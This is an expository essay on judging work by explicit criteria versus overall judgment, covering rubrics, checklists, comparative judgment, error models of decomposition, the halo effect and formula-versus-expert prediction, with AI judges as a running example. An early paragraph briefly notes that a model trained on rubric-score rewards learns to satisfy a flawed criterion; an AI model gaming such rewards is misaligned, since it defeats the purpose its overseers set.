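# Which kinds of work are judged better by explicit criteria, and which by overall judgment

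## What it means to judge work by explicit criteria

People can judge a piece of work as a whole or in parts. A teacher can read an essay and give it a single grade, or score the argument and the prose separately and add up the points. Medical examiners, employers, grant agencies and software teams face the same choice, and many use both methods. Splitting a judgment makes it easier to explain and check, but whether it also makes the judgment more accurate seems to depend on the kind of work.

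Artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now use sets of criteria to grade what language models write, often with another language model as the grader (an AI judge), and also use the scores as rewards in training. Training on a bad criterion teaches the model to satisfy it, which can do more harm than a few students losing marks in a classroom.

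### One memo, judged four ways

Suppose a company is up for sale, and a junior lawyer has to report which provisions of its main services contract a change of control would trigger. The task is one of 30 in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the same pool of lawyers judged legal work both by listed criteria and by comparison. The junior lawyer writes three pages, and four partners at the firm each judge them in their own way.

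One partner reads the memo and gives it 7 out of 10. This is a **holistic judgment**, a single verdict on the whole work without separate scores for its parts. Researchers often call it a **global rating** when the judge uses a scale, especially if the judge is an expert observer, such as a surgeon watching a trainee operate. The partner may have thought carefully about the memo, but the junior lawyer can't tell from the 7 whether it missed a clause or was just hard to read.

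Another partner uses a **rubric**, a set of criteria with points or levels. A criterion is one stated requirement or dimension for judging the work. The rubric (the numbers are invented) gives 3 points for finding the clause that lets the supplier terminate the contract, 2 for finding the clause that requires the supplier's consent, and 1 for stating the notice deadline. It subtracts 2 for citing a provision that isn't in the contract. The junior lawyer found both clauses, left out the deadline and cited a provision that doesn't exist, so the memo earns 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 points out of 6.

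**Aggregation** is the rule that turns criterion scores into one score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for AI judges, use a common version:

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *v* is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion with several levels, *v* can take values in between. Penalties have negative weights, so they lower the top of the fraction and leave the bottom alone, and the software resets any total below 0 to 0. The memo scores 3/6, or 0.5. (Some education specialists would not call this partner's list a rubric at all. They keep the word for instruments that also describe, in words, what work at each level looks like. AI researchers tend to use it more loosely.)

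A partner with less time uses a **checklist**, a list of items to mark as present or absent, such as whether the memo names the termination clause and whether it gives the deadline. The partner can then count the ticks, or can refuse to send the memo to the client until every item has one. These two aggregation rules can give opposite verdicts on the same ticks. A memo with nine ticks out of ten has a good count but fails if all ten items are required.

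The remaining partner gets this memo together with a colleague's memo on the same contract, and simply picks the better one. This is **comparative judgment**, a method that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. A single choice carries little information, so researchers collect many choices and turn them into a ranking. They often do this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each memo has an unknown strength *s*, and memo A beats memo B with probability

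s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A memo of strength 3 should therefore beat a memo of strength 1 three times out of four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the judges' choices. These strengths are only relative, so the best of ten bad memos still ranks first, and someone who sees only the ranking can't tell that none of the ten should go to a client.

### Writing criteria down, scoring them separately, combining them

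When people compare "using a rubric" with "using judgment", they often change three things at once. They write down the criteria, have the judge score each one separately, and combine the scores with a formula. But a judge can use written criteria without scoring each one, or score each one without using a formula to combine the scores.

The partner who gave the memo 7 out of 10 could have had the full list of criteria at hand. Education researchers call it a holistic rubric when the judge considers all the written criteria together and gives one score. In an analytic rubric, as Rao and Callison-Burch explain, the judge scores each criterion independently.

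**Decomposition** means replacing one judgment of quality with separate judgments on several criteria. One reason to do this is to limit the **halo effect**, the spread of a judge's overall impression into the scores for separate criteria. A law partner who enjoys a memo's prose, for example, may start to find its legal analysis convincing too. Developers can separate the judgments much further with AI judges. The *Autorubric* software sends the model a new request for every criterion, so three AI judges and ten criteria require thirty requests. A human grader who has just read the whole memo can't start afresh for each criterion.

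Scores on separate criteria can be combined by a fixed formula, which is called **mechanical combination**, or by the judgment of the person who gave them. For example, reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored grant applications due before January 2025 on significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment. They also weighed these criteria themselves to give each project an overall impact score, which NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, tells applicants is neither the sum nor the mean of the other scores.

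In *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (2000) argues that a judge can use a list of criteria without combining the results into one score. The usual procedure is to multiply the candidate's performance on each criterion by a weight and add up the products. Scriven considers this procedure invalid, partly because a single weight assumes that an extra point is worth the same at every level of performance, but he thinks the lists are valuable without it. For instance, a decathlete's results can go on a chart with ten bars that shows where the athlete is strong and weak, which may be all a coach needs. Only someone who wants to name a winner has to turn the ten results into one number.

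| Arrangement | Criteria in writing? | Separate scores? | Who or what combines them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced reader gives a grade | No | No | The reader |
| Reader gives a grade with the criteria in view | Yes | No | The reader |
| NIH grant review before 2025 | Yes | Yes | The reviewer |
| Points rubric | Yes | Yes | A formula |

Comparative judgment doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the judge may or may not have written criteria, and the final formula combines many people's choices instead of one person's scores.

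Suppose graders with a points rubric do better than graders who just give an overall mark. The written list may have reminded the rubric graders of something they would have overlooked, the separate scores may have reduced the halo effect, or the formula may have weighed the parts more consistently than people do in their heads. An experimenter who changed all three at once can't tell which helped, and a firm that copies the whole rubric may be adopting parts it doesn't need.

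### Lists for doing the work and lists for grading it

A checklist can serve two different purposes. The junior lawyer could use one to make sure nothing is missing before handing in the memo, and the partner could then use the same list to grade it.

Scriven's example of a list for carrying out a task is the preflight checklist. Its order matters, because a pilot has to set an instrument to zero before reading it, and nearly every item is necessary for a safe flight. His examples of lists that set out what makes something good include the ones judges use at skating and barbecue competitions. The two kinds can overlap, since a crew that completes the preflight list has also judged, in a sense, that the plane is fit to fly.

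A list for doing the work can be useful even if it is short and incomplete, as long as it covers the steps people tend to forget, because the professional's own skill takes care of the rest. But a list for grading has to be complete or nearly so, Scriven argues, since otherwise something can score well and still be poor because of a weakness the list leaves out. Overlapping items are also a problem, because the grader counts the same strength twice.

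So evidence about using a checklist to do work doesn't carry over to using one to judge work, or the reverse. If surgical teams make fewer mistakes with a checklist, it doesn't follow that counting ticks is a good way to measure how well a surgeon operates. Ticks can mislead even when safety is the only aim. Scriven reports a pilot's worry that some colleagues concentrated on checking off the preflight items and lost sight of what the items meant.

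### Testing a method when there is no answer key

A legal memo has no answer key, so a grader's accuracy is harder to check than on a multiple-choice exam. Yang and colleagues also point out that each method of judging is itself a definition of quality, so nobody can use either method's verdict to show that rubrics are better than comparison or worse. Researchers therefore have to study the problem indirectly, using two concepts from educational testing.

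**Reliability** is how far repeated judgments, or different judges, give the same result. **Validity** is how far a score tracks the quality its users want to measure. Validity depends on the purpose of the score. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, quoted in Shepard (2016), define it by whether evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) illustrates this with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is highly reliable and its results are strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because many men without cancer also have high readings and go on to have unnecessary biopsies. It remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Similarly, a rubric might be good enough for giving a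 junior lawyer feedback but not for deciding who becomes a partner.

**Agreement between judges** is the easiest thing to check. Two partners grade the same memos without consulting each other, and a researcher compares the results. Raw agreement can look better than it is. If each partner approved 90% of the memos completely at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

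kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two partners actually agreed on 91% of the memos, kappa would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

The biggest problem with agreement is that judges may agree on something irrelevant. If both partners are impressed by long memos, they will agree without measuring legal quality. A rubric can even build in this kind of agreement, since partners who award points for the number of pages will hardly ever disagree. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading, which is perfectly consistent and useless. The paper argues that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when only the formatting changes, but should change when the substance does, for example when someone deletes the word "may" from a claim that the evidence only weakly supports.

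The same caution applies to AI judges, which researchers often test by their agreement with human ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, argues that the level of agreement means little unless the reader knows which humans did the rating. Raters can agree with one another and still be rating something other than what the researcher intended.

**Later outcomes** offer a way to avoid this circularity. An employer can check whether the applicants with the highest interview scores became the best employees, and a hospital can check whether trainees who scored well have fewer complications with real patients. But outcomes depend on much besides the quality of the work. A legal brief can win or lose because of the facts or the law, regardless of how good it is, so Yang and colleagues decided against using court results to measure quality. Outcomes can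 also be missing for the most informative cases, such as rejected applicants, whose performance in the job the employer never sees.

Researchers in medical education often test an assessment method by having students and senior doctors perform the same task. If the seniors score higher, the researchers count it in the method's favour. Cook and Hatala regard this as weak evidence. They imagine a test of suturing that measures only sterile technique, not the stitches. Senior doctors would still score higher, because they are better at both, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that they had a good test of suturing. The comparison is more informative when the seniors don't score higher, because then something is probably wrong with the method.

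Finally, researchers can put **quality differences into the samples on purpose**. They might delete a key provision from a good memo, or instruct a language model to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version, as Yang and colleagues did. Then they check which method of judging recovers the intended order. This gives them something close to an answer key, but it depends on which qualities they chose to vary. If they varied depth of analysis and the rubric is mostly about finding the right clauses, the rubric will do badly for reasons that have little to do with rubrics in general. The better versions may also differ in some obvious way that a judge can easily notice. In the legal study they were nearly always longer, and it's hard to say how much length is a distraction and how much it reflects more thorough analysis. The samples may also be unrealistically consistent, since the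 language model was told to make each version better or worse in every respect at once. Real memos are often thorough but unclear, or sharp but incomplete, and a judge who can rank the generated versions may still struggle to choose between two memos like these.

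## Why splitting a judgment can reduce error or add to it

When a partner gives a legal memo 7 out of 10, the mark may be wrong because the partner was tired, overlooked a clause or enjoyed the prose. Scoring five criteria separately can help, because a score that is too high on one criterion may cancel out a score that is too low on another. But the rubric can leave out something that matters, and the five scores may all be too high or all too low. We can use a little algebra to work out when the gain is larger than the loss.

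### A model of the errors

Suppose every memo has a true quality Q on a ten-point scale, even though nobody can observe it directly. The criteria on the rubric account for part of it:

Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ + u

Here q₁ is how good the memo really is on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on. The remainder u is whatever else affects the memo's quality and can't be predicted from the listed criteria. If the rubric is mostly about finding the right clauses, u might include whether the client can act on the advice.

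A partner who gives an overall mark will miss Q by some amount. Variance measures the size of such errors, and equals the average squared error if the errors average out to zero. If the partner's typical error (the standard deviation) is 1.2 points, the variance s_H² is 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44.

A partner with the rubric makes a separate error on each criterion, e₁, e₂ and so on, and a formula adds up the weighted scores. The total misses Q by w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ − u, so the variance of the rubric's error is

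variance of u + Σ wᵢ²sᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The first sum runs over the criteria, with sᵢ² as the error variance on criterion i. The second runs over every pair of criteria. The covariance of a pair is positive if a partner who is too generous on one criterion tends to be too generous on the other. The rubric is more accurate than the overall mark if the whole expression is smaller than s_H².

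Cho's industrial engineering dissertation, *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (1992), similarly follows the engineers Mosleh and Bier in separating modelling errors, such as leaving out an important component, from errors in judging the components. Cho excludes modelling errors from the calculations, which here would mean assuming that u is zero. That makes splitting look better than it may be in practice.

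The model assumes that quality adds up, so that a strength in one place can make up for a weakness in another. Often it can't, since a memo about the wrong contract is useless however well it reads. Any error from this assumption is included in u, as is any error from badly chosen weights. The model also ignores constant errors. A partner who marks every memo one point too low would still rank them correctly, but would fail some that deserved to pass. Finally, the model assumes that the errors on the criteria are unrelated to u.

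### Five criteria against one overall mark

Take a rubric with five criteria, each with a weight of 0.2. Suppose that the partner is less accurate on each criterion than on the memo as a whole, with a typical error of 1.5 points instead of 1.2. If the five errors are independent, the criterion errors contribute

5 × 0.2² × 1.5² = 0.45

to the variance, compared with 1.44 for the overall mark. The rubric is therefore more accurate unless u has a variance above 0.99. In other words, the memos would have to differ by about a full point, typically, in ways that the rubric misses. It may seem odd that five worse judgments can make a better one, but this is just what averaging does to independent errors.

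Suppose the errors are correlated at 0.6. Each of the ten pairs of criteria then adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 1.5², or 0.108. The total rises from 0.45 to 1.53, and the rubric is less accurate than the overall mark even if it leaves nothing out. With these numbers, the two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.55.

The comparison changes again if several partners grade each memo independently and the firm averages their scores.

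| Error variance | One judge | Average of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Rubric, independent errors | 0.45 + variance of u | 0.11 + variance of u |
| Rubric, errors correlated at 0.6 | 1.53 + variance of u | 0.38 + variance of u |

Averaging four partners' marks divides the variance of their own errors by four if those errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce u, because they all use the same incomplete list. The rubric is then the better choice only if the variance of u is below about 0.25, compared with 0.99 for a single judge. So a list that helps one grader may be too incomplete for a panel. This assumes the partners make different mistakes. If all four are impressed by long memos, averaging their overall marks won't remove that error, but a rubric that directs their attention elsewhere might.

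Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but there is some evidence about when overall marks are noisy. Cho reviews research in which random error in overall judgments grew with the number of dimensions people tried to consider. In a study by Pitz, Heerboth and Sachs, people's overall ratings of hypothetical apartments were less sensitive to differences between the apartments than scores built from separate attributes. This suggests that splitting could help most with complicated work. But a complete list is probably also hardest to write for complicated work, so s_H² and the variance of u may well rise together, which is one reason the question has no general answer.

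### The halo effect

One source of correlation between errors is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920. Army officers had rated their subordinates on separate qualities such as intelligence, physique and leadership, and Thorndike thought the ratings were far too closely correlated to describe the men accurately.

A halo in effect adds the same error to every score. If a partner likes the memo's prose and adds a point to each of the five criteria, the average is a point too high, just as a single overall mark would have been. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the error variance of 2.25 on each criterion consists of 1.35 shared by all the criteria and 0.90 specific to that criterion. Averaging over the five criteria reduces the 0.90 to 0.18 but leaves the 1.35 unchanged.

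A halo effect is hard to spot from scores alone, because good writers tend to do several things well, so their scores on different criteria should correlate somewhat even without one. Comparing different kinds of judges helps. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had each rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers took each group's median ratings and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the scores on one criterion matched the scores on another. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

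For the crowd workers, alpha averaged 0.45 over the six pairs of criteria, and every pair was between 0.36 and 0.57. They came close to rating the same thing four times. For the experts the average was 0.05. The experts did see some connections, with an alpha of 0.52 between coherence and relevance and 0.43 between consistency and fluency, but the other four pairs were slightly negative. (Two AI judges that received a separate prompt for each criterion averaged 0.10 and 0.06, although they grouped the criteria differently from the experts.)

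The crowd's ratings were also a poor guide to the experts'. Alpha between the two groups was 0.02 for coherence and 0.06 for relevance, and it was negative for consistency and fluency. Checking agreement within each group would not have revealed this. SummEval reported an alpha of 0.49 among the crowd workers, higher than the 0.41 among the experts in their first round of rating. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings.

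Some of the difference between the groups may come from how they used the scale, since alpha also falls when one set of scores is generally higher than the other. The experts' median rating for fluency was the maximum of 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. The 0.45 therefore isn't an estimate of the model's error correlation and can't be used as one in the formula. It's still strong evidence that people can score four criteria separately without judging each one independently.

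Halo can occasionally make a total more accurate. Suppose a partner senses that the client couldn't act on the advice, but the rubric has no line for that, so the partner takes a point off for organization instead. The organization score is wrong, but the total is closer to the memo's true quality because it now includes part of u. This breaks the assumption that criterion errors are unrelated to u. Training judges to stick strictly to the criteria could therefore make totals less accurate if the list is incomplete.

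### Splitting up numerical estimates

Researchers can test splitting more directly on questions with a known numerical answer. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of forecasting the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people have no idea what the figure would be, but they might do better by multiplying estimates of, say, the number of households, the share that keep exotic animals, the share of those that would subscribe, and the number of issues a year.

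MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting an estimate to work when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors on the parts don't have a strong positive correlation. Multiplying the estimates compounds shared errors. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

To test this, they recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to answer directly or in parts. Six of the ten questions had answers in the millions or billions, and four had answers of about 4,000 or less. The table gives the average error as a ratio (a geometric mean), so 1 is a perfect answer and 2 means people were typically off by a factor of two.

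| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Bank failures | 10.45 | 19.50 |
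| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |

Splitting improved five of the six estimates of large numbers, some enormously, although the improvements for shoes and pants were not statistically significant. It made three of the four estimates of smaller numbers worse. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed two earlier studies, in which splitting reduced the error on all nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers and made no overall difference on the other six.

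Splitting can fail when the parts are no easier to estimate than the total, as with the question about Argentine immigrants. People's guesses about the parts varied as much as their guesses about the total, and the median participant got one part, the population of the United States, wrong by a factor of nearly two. But for the wheat harvest, the parts were easier to estimate than the total.

People were overconfident with either method. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and those who answered in parts expected 33%. The real figures were 11% and 9%.

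The largest improvements probably don't carry over to judging the quality of a memo. They came from sparing people a guess at a number too large to picture, and a ten-point scale doesn't allow errors as large as a factor of 93. The failures in the table also don't show that rubrics will fail under the same conditions, because a rubric averages its parts instead of multiplying them. Percentage errors compound in a product, so each part has to be considerably easier to judge than the whole. In a weighted average, independent errors shrink, which is why the rubric in the worked example could be more accurate even though every part was harder to judge.

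A sound multiplication formula, unlike the additive model, leaves nothing out, so the experiment hardly tests the problem of u. Uncertainty about the whole and errors that go in the same direction matter in both models, so their importance does seem to carry over.

### Rating lectures and jobs

*Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (Jako and Murphy, 1990) reports an experiment closer to grading, in which people rated videotaped lectures at three levels of decomposition. When the judgment was split further, raters agreed more and their ratings were more accurate. Asking raters to estimate how often the lecturer did various effective and ineffective things, instead of using ordinary rating scales, didn't help.

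This is probably the best direct evidence here that splitting can improve judgments of quality. But researchers who study performance ratings usually measure accuracy by comparing them with expert ratings of the same performance. If the experts use the same list of dimensions, the comparison can't detect anything missing from the list. It can show that people have become better at applying the list, but not that the list captures what makes a lecture good.

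Two studies of job analysis had more mixed results. Job analysis means describing what a job requires, often so that an employer can set hiring standards or pay. People can rate the job as a whole or rate its tasks one at a time. Sanchez and Levine (1994), in *The Impact of Raters' Cognition on Judgment Accuracy*, had 86 people in three jobs use one of these methods and trained about half of them in making the inferences involved. Rating separate tasks generally improved the ratings when the tasks were less complex than the job as a whole, which fits MacGregor and Armstrong's condition that the parts should be easier. The training worked when people had a low to moderate number of tasks to rate.

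Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* summarizes an earlier study by Cornelius and Lyness, in which 115 people evaluated their own jobs on 13 scales on two occasions. Some gave overall ratings, some rated the parts and a formula combined those ratings, and others rated the parts and then gave their own overall ratings.

The formula produced the most agreement among people with the same job. But simple overall ratings were just as consistent when people repeated them, and they matched the ratings of job analysts and supervisors just as closely. The formula might therefore be worthwhile for an employer who wants comparable answers from hundreds of workers, but perhaps not for one who wants the most accurate description of a single job.

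People who rated the parts and then formed an overall judgment themselves did worst on every measure. Many institutions use this arrangement, as the NIH did for grant applications. The study doesn't show whether the same would happen with expert reviewers, who have more practice at weighing such things than most people have at analyzing their own jobs. But it does suggest that splitting a judgment can fail to reduce error, or even add to it, if the judge then has to combine the parts unaided.

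### How many criteria to use

Cho reports that the decision theorist Ward Edwards advised in 1977 against splitting a judgment into too many parts: "eight dimensions is plenty, and fifteen is too many". Cho wanted to find out whether there was a more systematic way to choose the number.

In the simplest case, the criteria have equal weights and independent errors, and judging one criterion is as error-prone as judging the whole. The typical random error of the total is then the error of an overall rating divided by the square root of the number of criteria. A second criterion reduces it by 29%, a third by another 18%, a fourth by 13%, a fifth by about 10%, and each further criterion by less. Unequal weights reduce the benefit, and it disappears if one criterion gets all the weight. If the judge also has to choose the weights on each occasion, the weights vary too. In Cho's worst case, a score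 from two criteria is 22% more variable than an overall rating.

Halo makes the returns diminish much sooner. The next table leaves out u and extends the earlier example, in which the typical error on each criterion is 1.5 and an overall mark has an error variance of 1.44.

| Number of criteria | Independent errors | Correlated at 0.3 | Correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.46 | 1.80 |
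| 5 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.68 | 1.35 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the grader needs ten criteria to match the overall mark, and even an unlimited number would be only slightly better. Reducing the halo, perhaps by having different people score different criteria, would then help more than adding criteria.

In the table, the error on each criterion stays the same as the list grows, but in practice it may fall or rise. Narrower criteria can reduce it, because "names the termination clause" is easier to judge than "identifies the relevant provisions". However, a grader with forty items may start to rush and make larger errors.

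Cho also tested this with people. Participants evaluated six hypothetical jobs at four levels of detail, from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes, and repeated the evaluations two weeks later. The more attributes they used, the smaller the difference between their two sets of scores, though each additional attribute again helped less. But the correlation between the two sets did not improve significantly, so the order of the jobs may not have become more stable even though the scores did.

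One possible explanation is that an average of twelve ratings tends to land near the middle of the scale. If all six jobs score between 5 and 6, their scores can't differ much between the two sessions, but a small change can alter which job comes first. Stable scores therefore may not mean a stable ranking, which is what a grader needs to choose a winner. A correlation based on only six jobs is also imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a real improvement. It measured only how consistent people were and didn't test whether their judgments were right.

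The effect of a longer list also depends on whether it covers something new or only subdivides what the shorter list covered. Adding a criterion for whether the client can act on the advice brings part of u into the score, which averaging cannot do. Replacing one criterion about citations with three narrower ones leaves u unchanged and may also change the weights. In a 1983 study that Cho describes, Weber had people evaluate cars on either four or five attributes. The lists differed only in that the longer one split the cost per mile into depreciation and yearly operating costs. People gave these two parts significantly more total weight than others gave the undivided cost. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found the same tendency in 1988 with other sets of attributes.

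A points rubric can produce this distortion through arithmetic alone. If every item is worth one point, three items on citations count three times as much as one on the quality of the advice, even if nobody intended it. Whoever writes the rubric can avoid this by first deciding what share of the points citations should get, then dividing that share among the citation items.

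## Combining the parts by formula or in the head

Once a partner has scored a memo on five criteria, they can reach a verdict by adding up the scores with fixed weights, or by looking them over and deciding. Psychologists have argued about this choice since 1954, when Paul Meehl, a psychologist and psychotherapist, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" here means that a person combines the information in their head, even if that person is a dean or a personnel manager. "Statistical", or "mechanical", means that the information is combined by a formula.

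Most of the evidence concerns predictions about people, such as which students will get good grades, rather than judgments of work. Predictions are easier to study because researchers can later check them against what happened.

### Meehl's claim

Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the expert or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces long extracts from Meehl's book, which show how simple some of the formulas were.

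In one study, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting their high school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counselors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers, other test results, an eight-page form and an interviewer's notes, and they also met each student. For the men, the clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with their grades (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.35 for the counselors' predictions. For the women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the extra information gave the counselors no measurable advantage.

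In another study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess applied a kind of checklist to 1,000 parole cases from Illinois prisons, counting how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, pointed toward success or failure. Among the prisoners expected to succeed, the count was right 76% of the time, slightly less often than two prison psychiatrists (85% and 80%). Among those expected to fail, it was right 69% of the time, and the psychiatrists only 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also label cases doubtful, which probably inflated their percentages.

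In the study closest to rubric grading, skilled readers of case records read each client's first interview and rated several fairly complex factors. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, their predictions had no validity and they didn't agree with one another.

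Meehl was fairly cautious about this evidence. Some studies had tested a formula on the same people whose data had set its weights, which makes the formula look more accurate than it would be on new people. Researchers had often said little about the clinicians' skill. And nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis.

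### How large the difference is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later and much larger review, covered 136 studies of health and behavior. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl, in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes, wrote that clinicians did better in no more than 5%. In about half the studies, then, the two were close.

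*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with overall judgment in hiring and admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome. A formula fitted to one group partly reflects that group's peculiarities, so it predicts less well for the next group. The researchers corrected for this in two ways. For the main estimate, they assumed that the employer or college keeps refining the weights as data come in. For the strict estimate, they assumed that it sets the weights once and reuses them.

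| Outcome | Expert | Formula, main estimate | Formula, strict estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's advantage is largest for job performance and training, although the training figures come from only 188 people. With the strict estimate, it disappears for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, but it never reverses. Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 graduate students, in which the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

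In many of these studies the experts knew the organization and had information that the formula lacked, yet they still did worse on average. But the formula's correlation of 0.44 with job performance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between employees, so an employer who switches to a formula will still make many mistakes.

### Why equal weights often suffice

Many of these formulas got their weights from regression, which finds the weights that best predict known outcomes. A law firm that grades memos usually has no such outcomes, so someone has to choose the weights by judgment, but this matters less than one might expect.

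*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared judges with formulas whose weights nobody had optimized. Some formulas used equal weights. Others used random weights with only the sign fixed, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favor. A third kind, the "model of the judge", used weights inferred from the judge's own past predictions. The table shows each method's correlation with the actual outcome. For regression, the weights were fitted on one part of the data and the correlation was calculated on another.

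| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

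Even random weights did better than the average judge in every row. Equal weights also did better than regression except in the first row, where the researchers had 861 patients to learn from. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each piece of information before its weights do better than equal ones on new cases. (The admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row is a shaky figure, because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings.)

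The model of the judge did better than the judge because people don't apply their own policies consistently. A dean may give letters of recommendation a lot of weight on Monday and hardly any on Tuesday, and the model averages this out. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right for 74% of the firms, and the models of the officers for 72%. When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, which had very skewed distributions, most of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

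Equal weights work well because moderate changes in the weights rarely change the ranking much. Suppose one grader counts analysis twice as much as prose, and another does the opposite. If the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, the graders' totals have a correlation of

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When analysis and prose are unrelated, this value is 0.80, as in Dawes's example. It rises to 0.93 if r is 0.5, because good analysts then tend to write well too, and falls to 0.50 if r is −0.5. So the weights matter a good deal when criteria compete, as thoroughness and brevity often do.

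Equal weighting also requires comparable scales. Applicants' scores on the Graduate Record Examination ran from about 500 to 800 and their college grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so anyone who added the raw numbers would in effect ignore the grades. Similarly, if nearly every memo graded with a rubric gets 4 out of 5 for prose while the scores for analysis range from 1 to 5, analysis will decide the ranking, whatever the official weights are.

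Dawes's argument also requires that more of each quality is better whatever the level of the others, but the true value need not be a sum of the qualities. In one experiment, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses, which depended on products of their size, shape and grayness. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the true values, while an equally weighted sum reached 0.97. A sum still works badly for a memo about the wrong contract, because it gives credit for other qualities that no longer matter.

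The same approach can settle a dispute about quality when there is no outcome to predict. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, civil liberties groups objected, and both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue about particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the psychologists weighted the three equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, and everyone accepted it. Dawes adds that only eight bullets were not clearly inferior to some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. Much of the benefit therefore came from separating the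 questions, before the ratings were combined.

### Experts judge the parts, a formula combines them

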